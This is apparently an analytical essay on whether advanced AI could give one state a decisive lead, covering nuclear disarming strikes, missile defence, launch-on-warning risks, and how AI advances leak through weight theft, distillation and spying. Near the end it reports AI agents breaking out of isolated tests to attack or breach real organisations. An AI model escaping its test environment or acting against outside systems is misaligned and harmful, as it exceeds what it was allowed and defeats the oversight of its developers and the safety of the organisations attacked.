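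An attacker would also find it hard to test its malware. Trying it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker would usually have to plant the malware long before using it, and the rival might find it in the meantime. Under Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, an attack on infrastructure that disrupted Russia's nuclear response could itself justify using nuclear weapons.

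Even an attack that destroyed a country might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed Britain. The letter may tell them to retaliate.

### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If Russia used no decoys, they would stop about 24 of the 45 Russian warheads that survived in the earlier example, and the other 21 would get through.

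AI could predict missiles' paths, help tell warheads from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn to tell warheads from decoys using examples, and rivals can hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel underneath any missile defence.

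A modest missile defence would be far more useful after a first strike than before one. A system that could stop 50 warheads would be almost useless against the 1,796 Russia has deployed, but it might stop most of those that survived a surprise attack. This helps explain why Russian leaders have long regarded American missile defence as a threat to their ability to retaliate, even though it could not stop a full Russian attack.

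### The earlier warning from Lieber and Press

Long before the current interest in AI, some scholars thought nuclear arsenals were becoming vulnerable. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. They analysed how an American surprise attack might disarm Russia, whose forces had decayed since the Soviet collapse. Pimpale considers several of their assumptions optimistic. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press renewed the warning in 2023 and argued that new conventional wars had made nuclear escalation more likely.

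In 2017 Lieber and Press based their case on better sensors and more accurate missiles. Accuracy matters a great deal against hardened silos because the distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power. Halving a missile's miss distance is therefore as useful as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Silos that would once probably have survived most attacks may no longer offer much protection.

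Since 2006, Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count about 207 of the newer Yars missiles, some of them on trucks, and eight new Borei-class submarines. But the programme has been slow. Sarmat, a heavy missile that Russia meant to introduce in 2018, had only its second known successful flight test in May 2026.

China's nuclear forces have changed more since 2006, when China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. It has now loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and is building an early-warning system. An attacker would face many more targets than Lieber and Press considered, although China's practice of storing warheads separately from its missiles could still make a surprise attack tempting.

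Even weak states can now damage nuclear forces at known bases. In 2025, Ukrainian drones hit several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, reducing the fleet from roughly 67 to about 60. The attack shows that a nuclear power can leave part of its arsenal badly exposed, but it is poor evidence about submarines or missiles on hidden trucks, because the bombers were parked in the open.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

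Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. The attacker has to prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. AI could make most of this affordable by designing satellites, drones and interceptors much more cheaply.

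The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. The defence loses if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it wins if AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile. Pimpale thinks such a reduction could let a superpower afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

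Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, whereas the example needs a hundredfold fall. The evidence for even a tenfold fall is thin. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper production.

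Pimpale replies that research costs also raise the price of components. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000 but contains only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This is a fair point, but the price is high largely because companies make so few star trackers. An order for 100,000 satellites would spread the research costs over many more units even without AI, and a rival with large factories, such as China, could make the same saving.

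Pimpale thinks an attack would be easiest in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and most mobile launchers are in their garages. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while its leaders might need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a reply. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea.

However, an attacker that had to deploy many interceptors first would struggle to surprise its rival. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare. A rival that noticed the preparations could keep more submarines at sea and move its launchers onto the roads. The attacker might disguise its weapons as, for example, orbiting data centres, but a single spy could ruin the plan by exposing them.

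Two to five years is also much longer than the United States' current lead over China in AI, which Pimpale thinks is seven months. Pimpale expects the leader to pull further ahead as AI improves itself and laboratories guard their secrets better. If the lead stayed at seven months, then for most of the time the leader was building, the rival would have AI at least as good as the leader had at the start.

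### What each outcome would mean for the leader

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the country that builds AGI first will not rule the world. It could still win wars in places that its nuclear rivals would not risk their own cities to defend. If China won the race, for example, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose what Goldstein and Salib call the power to police the globe.

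If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect danger whoever wins. A country that could destroy its rivals' arsenals might demand tribute or annex territory, and its rivals would take great risks to prevent that. In an extreme case, a rival could hide a large stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to explode it there, causing a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop this, because the warheads would not have to travel. But studies of nuclear winter attribute the cooling mainly to smoke from burning cities, so explosions in a remote place might not cause one. The threat would also be hard to believe, because a person would have to decide to carry it out, whereas Kahn's Doomsday Machine would go off automatically.

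### How countermeasures can make accidents more likely

A rival would have less extreme options. The simplest is to build more launchers. If it had 200 launchers instead of 100, and the attacker still had a 95% chance of destroying each one, ten would survive on average and the attacker would have about one chance in 28,000 of destroying them all.

Adding warheads to existing missiles is quicker but less useful, because it would not increase the number of missiles that survive, only the damage each could do. Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% this way, and New START, the treaty that limited that arsenal, expired in February 2026. Adding the warheads might take months for submarines and could take years for land-based missiles.

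Decoys, netting and tunnels are cheap and do not require advanced AI, though AI could improve them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* repeats his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine". An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes hypothetical examples, including false images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

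None of these measures requires a government to decide faster. Hidden submarines make accidental war less likely, because their owner can wait to find out whether an attack is real. Fetter and Sankaran see a similar benefit in large constellations of small communication and warning satellites, which would be much harder to destroy than the few large ones that nuclear forces use now.

Launching on warning, or firing as soon as sensors report an attack, leaves the attacker with empty silos to hit, but it is more dangerous because the sensors can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose a country has a serious false alarm every ten years and a 1% chance of launching by mistake each time. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental war is about 5%. If fear of a surprise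 attack leaves less time for checking and raises the chance of a mistake to 5% per alarm, the total rises to about 23%.

Russian policy already allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. The 2024 doctrine also covers a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Widening the set of warnings that can lead to a launch creates more chances for a false alarm.

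Some governments have gone further and made retaliation partly automatic. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy says the system would trigger retaliation automatically, while the Modern War Institute describes it as semi-automated, passing authority down to lower ranks, and says Russia has reportedly kept it. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want the United States to build a similar AI-enabled system.

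Automatic retaliation protects against an attack on the command system, the shared weakness that helped the attacker most in the earlier example. But as with Kahn's machine, an error could set it off, and there might be no one like Petrov to overrule it. Goldstein and Salib suggest a version that would launch unless someone regularly sent it a coded signal to stop. A technical fault that blocked the signal could start a war.

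As further precautions, governments might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, reduce communication with their submarines, or make mobile launchers drive faster. Winter-Levy warns that each of these would make accidents more likely. A leader's AI programme could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war even if it never came close to disarming anyone.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends that nuclear powers keep humans in control of every launch decision and stop planning for immediate retaliation. Dropping plans for immediate retaliation would give leaders more time to think, but a government that doubted its weapons would survive an attack would be very reluctant to accept this change. Accepting it is easier for a country with well-hidden submarines than for one that relies on missiles in silos.

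### Whether rivals would have time to adapt

Many experts who disagree about disarming strikes accept the same list of technologies and countermeasures. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, says AI is making it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and missiles, that nobody could reliably track until recently. He also says that no technological advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better. A disarming strike depends on whether the advantage lasts long enough for someone to use it.

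Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage depends on new satellites and interceptors, rivals can watch the launches and respond. Pimpale believes the leader would still win, because its AI would find an answer to each countermeasure before the rival could invent the next one. But the rival might only have to buy more camouflage netting, while the leader would have to design, launch and test a new sensor.

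A software advance could give rivals much less warning. If a better AI system suddenly found launchers in images the United States already collected, Russia and China might not know anything had changed. Their arsenals could be vulnerable for months before they responded. This is the strongest reason to think a fast takeoff could make a disarming strike possible, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy both say governments should prepare for it.

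Delays in turning an invention into a usable force would slow both sides, but the defender can start earlier. Russia can build decoys and send more submarines to sea as soon as it worries that the United States might have an AI system that can find Russian launchers, even if it doesn't know how the system would work.

### How certain a leader would have to be

The required certainty depends partly on how much damage the leader would accept. In the example with 100 launchers and a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 0.6%, so a leader that would accept no nuclear explosions on its territory would not attack. But the chance that no more than five survive is 62%, and a leader that would accept five explosions might consider it.

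American strategists have argued for decades about whether it would be useful to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists say that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. They would therefore value AI that could find most of a rival's weapons, while the academic theorists would consider it mainly dangerous.

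Whether a government would attempt a disarming strike also depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. In peacetime, it can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking. But if it thinks the rival is about to launch anyway, destroying 90% of the rival's weapons first might save millions of its own people. In a crisis, a government might therefore consider a strike it would never order in peacetime, although by then the rival would probably have hidden its launchers and sent its submarines to sea.

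Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might doubt the report, and nobody could test it without starting a war. Even if the system had been right about every launcher spies could check, China might have fooled the sensors about the others, and the system would still report complete certainty.

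## Whether a lead would survive theft and imitation

A leader would have to stay ahead until its weapons were ready, and Pimpale thinks preparing a disarming strike would take two to five years. Britain once tried to keep a technology to itself for much longer. In the late eighteenth century it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Kokotajlo mentions Britain's failure but thinks technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from an AI project.

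### How AI technology leaks

A rival can steal a finished AI model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A thief inside the laboratory's network who could send out 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to copy them. If the laboratory capped outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, the theft would take three months, giving the laboratory much longer to notice. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

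With enough chips, a thief can run a stolen model as well as its maker can. But the weights do not show how to train a better model, so after a single theft the thief would start to fall behind again. To keep up, it would also need the leader's methods.

Researchers who move between companies take their knowledge of many of those methods with them. California, where several leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some employees also take documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

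Rivals can learn a great deal without breaking any law. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Rivals can also study a product once it is on sale. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it never needs the first model's weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

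A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best models private, but it would lose the income from selling them. In 2019 Kokotajlo did not think this would be much of a problem. DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leading project could run on investors' or government money for about five years while it hid its discoveries. Training and running the best models has since become far more expensive, so a company would now find this harder, though a rich government could still afford it.

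### Hanson's case that innovations spread too widely

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could leave everyone else behind, and that his argument would hold even if this took two years. Hanson thought one project was very unlikely to get so far ahead, because progress usually comes from many small innovations in many places.

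According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead tends to be small when competitors use the same standards, need each other's products, or can learn about each other's work.

Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if any group could have got far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

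Hanson also compared the three events he thought had most sped up growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could not copy them, but late adopters of farming and industry still made large gains. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later two cases, and expected this to continue with AI. He called such comparisons useful but weak evidence, which seems right for a trend drawn from three cases.

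Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard for AI systems to share what they learned. Two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. An improvement to one AI's code might also be useless to another with a different design, so whatever an AI gained by improving itself would mostly stay with it. Hanson answered that new technologies start in many incompatible forms and then converge. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol before manufacturers settled on a common approach.

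On this point, AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, and engineers can often use one laboratory's techniques at another. Distillation works even between models with different designs, because it trains one model on another's answers, which are ordinary text. The transformer itself was a big insight, but its inventors published it, and much of the later progress has come from smaller improvements and more computing power.

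However, Hanson was arguing against the idea that a small team could take over the world within weeks. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his summary of a later debate, he says it is quite unlikely that one team's new design would be powerful enough for that. A government that already controls a large share of the world's chips would not start from nothing. Technology can also spread among a few strong states and still leave everyone else defenceless, as it did in the age of European empires.

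They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and other people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, but not from Soviet spies.

### Ding's case that adoption matters more than invention

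Even innovations that nobody hides can spread slowly. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned a study that found some factories were five times as productive as others, and that the less efficient ones could take ten years to go out of business.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise and fall partly because of how quickly they spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. He thinks this mattered more than a lead in an important new industry, such as textiles or chemicals, which many historians credit for a country's rise. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States, which adopted machine-based manufacturing more widely, overtook Britain as the leading economy.

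In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding applies this argument to China. He finds that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software, even though China's patents, scientific papers and research spending make it look ready to become a scientific superpower. He compares China with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. His evidence on robots may be out of date, since Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

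If Ding is right, a rival could steal an invention and still gain little from it, because its companies and armed forces would first have to learn to use it. But the leader would have to learn too, and a head start of a few months would matter little if adoption took decades. AI might speed up adoption by doing the work of engineers whom a country would otherwise have to train. Ding's cases also concern which great power had the strongest economy, and none of them ended with one state ruling the others.

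### Why stolen weapon designs are hard to use

Advanced weapons may be even harder to copy than civilian technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, and that this outweighs the effects of globalisation and better communications. They reject the "advantage of backwardness", the idea, held by many scholars, that a rising state could catch up cheaply by using the leader's research.

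Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters. The United States brought the F-22 into service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about 12 years later.

One reason is that a very small fault can make a modern fighter fail. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in an aircraft with only one engine. If that were the risk on each flight, 100 single-engine fighters each flying 200 times a year would have 20 engine failures a year. Software causes similar trouble. In War on the Rocks, a defence website, the Gillis mention a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean nearly 30,000 defects in a fighter with five million lines. A thief could not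 learn from stolen blueprints how to find and fix the defects in its own version.

The Gillis therefore think that Americans worry too much about Chinese spying. In The Washington Post, they respond to people such as Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, who feared that cyber-espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

Complexity may not be the only thing that has slowed China down. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) notes that export controls and intellectual property law also keep technology from spreading, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. It adds that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical barriers alone are not high enough. China has also made progress since 2019. It now builds J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones and has a second stealth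 fighter, the J-35.

The Gillis' argument applies better to the weapons that AI might design than to AI itself. A thief who steals the plans for a fighter still has to build the engine, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product that needs only chips to run. Suppose a rival stole both a superintelligence and its design for submarine-detecting satellites. The rival could use the superintelligence almost at once but might need years to build the satellites. The superintelligence could help with that work, so a theft of weights might make weapons easier to copy too.

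### Whether copying would speed up as well

Leaks that take months may be too slow to help rivals if the leader is advancing much faster than normal. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued, without much confidence, that even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because they would still depend on people and institutions. He later used a similar argument against Davidson's claim that copying makes it hard for one country to outgrow the world.

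Suppose a leader makes progress at ten times the normal pace, and its rival copies each advance six months later. The rival is then always missing the leader's last six months of work, which would have taken five years at the normal pace. If the rival's own AI cuts the copying delay to one month, it is missing only ten months of normal progress. The general rule is:

gap in normal progress = leader's speed × copying delay

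| Leader's speed | Copying delay | Gap in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 times normal | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10 times normal | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10 times normal | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 times normal | 6 months | 50 years |

In the row with an 18-day delay, copying speeds up as much as invention does, so the gap is the same as before progress accelerated.

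Davidson expected copying to speed up about that much. Imitators start with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, so Davidson saw no reason why AI should help inventors more. He also thought rivals learned more from what companies sold and published than from spies. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining human engineers, who would be too slow to copy the work of a superintelligence. He agreed that copying might be almost as fast as invention if the rival had an equally capable AI.

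They therefore disagree mainly about how good the rival's AI would be. A rival only slightly behind can use its AI to copy quickly and keep the gap small, but if it is far behind, its AI copies slowly and the gap may keep growing. Sytsma's economic model has a similar tipping point. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a rival six months behind might be unable to copy quickly enough. But he thought it could catch up in AI once software progress slowed, and would then have time to respond if the leader still needed years to build its new factories.

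A company with an essential product might also refuse to help the leader. In Davidson's example, ASML could wait six months and sell its chipmaking machines to whoever was in second place. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence would overcome such a refusal by buying the company, hiring its staff or going to its suppliers. Davidson expected that going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years' worth of the suppliers' output.

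A lead equal to five years of normal progress also has to be useful within six months, because after that the rival has the same designs. If the leader needs two years to build a new weapon, the rival will have had the plans for 18 months by the time the first one is ready.

### How well AI laboratories guard their secrets

Kokotajlo expects leaks to become rarer as AI takes over research. Eventually no human would know the important secrets, so a foreign government would have nobody to bribe and could not place a spy among the researchers. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline. But this protection would come only after AI had replaced human researchers, and a rival could steal the model weights before then.

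*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal model weights and describes five levels of security. A laboratory at the highest level could withstand the most capable states, even if they made the theft a top priority. According to the report, no laboratory could reach that level yet, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was not meant to stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

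A leader also has to control its own AI systems. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A company that cannot keep its agents inside a test should not assume that they will never leak its technology, although breaking into other organisations is different from giving secrets to a rival.

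### What the measured gap means

Current leads in AI are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average matches Pimpale's figure.

The delay is also short for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that it averaged about three months. Open-weight models can come from any country, which helps explain why this delay is shorter than the one for Chinese models. Developers cannot take back weights they have released, so even a state with no AI laboratory can use the capabilities the leaders had a few months earlier, if it has the chips.

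These figures describe AI progress at today's pace. If progress became ten times faster and rivals still took seven months to catch up, the gap would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. The gap would be smaller if rivals' own AI helped them copy faster.

Estimates of this kind usually compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These comparisons can understate the leader's advantage. The leader may have a better model that it has not released. A rival's model trained on answers from the leader's model may do well on familiar tests but badly on new problems. And once both models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer show which is better.

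Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of military power. A benchmark measures how well a model performs a task, not how many copies of it a country can run. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that country can use ten times as many copies to design weapons. The other country might still have more factories to build the weapons it designs, and its armed forces might adopt AI faster. Many military tasks, such as steering a drone, also do not need the most advanced model.

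In cyberwarfare, a lead of a few months might be enough to do serious damage, because the leader could use a newly discovered weakness before its rival found and repaired it. The same lead would matter much less for weapons that take years to build.
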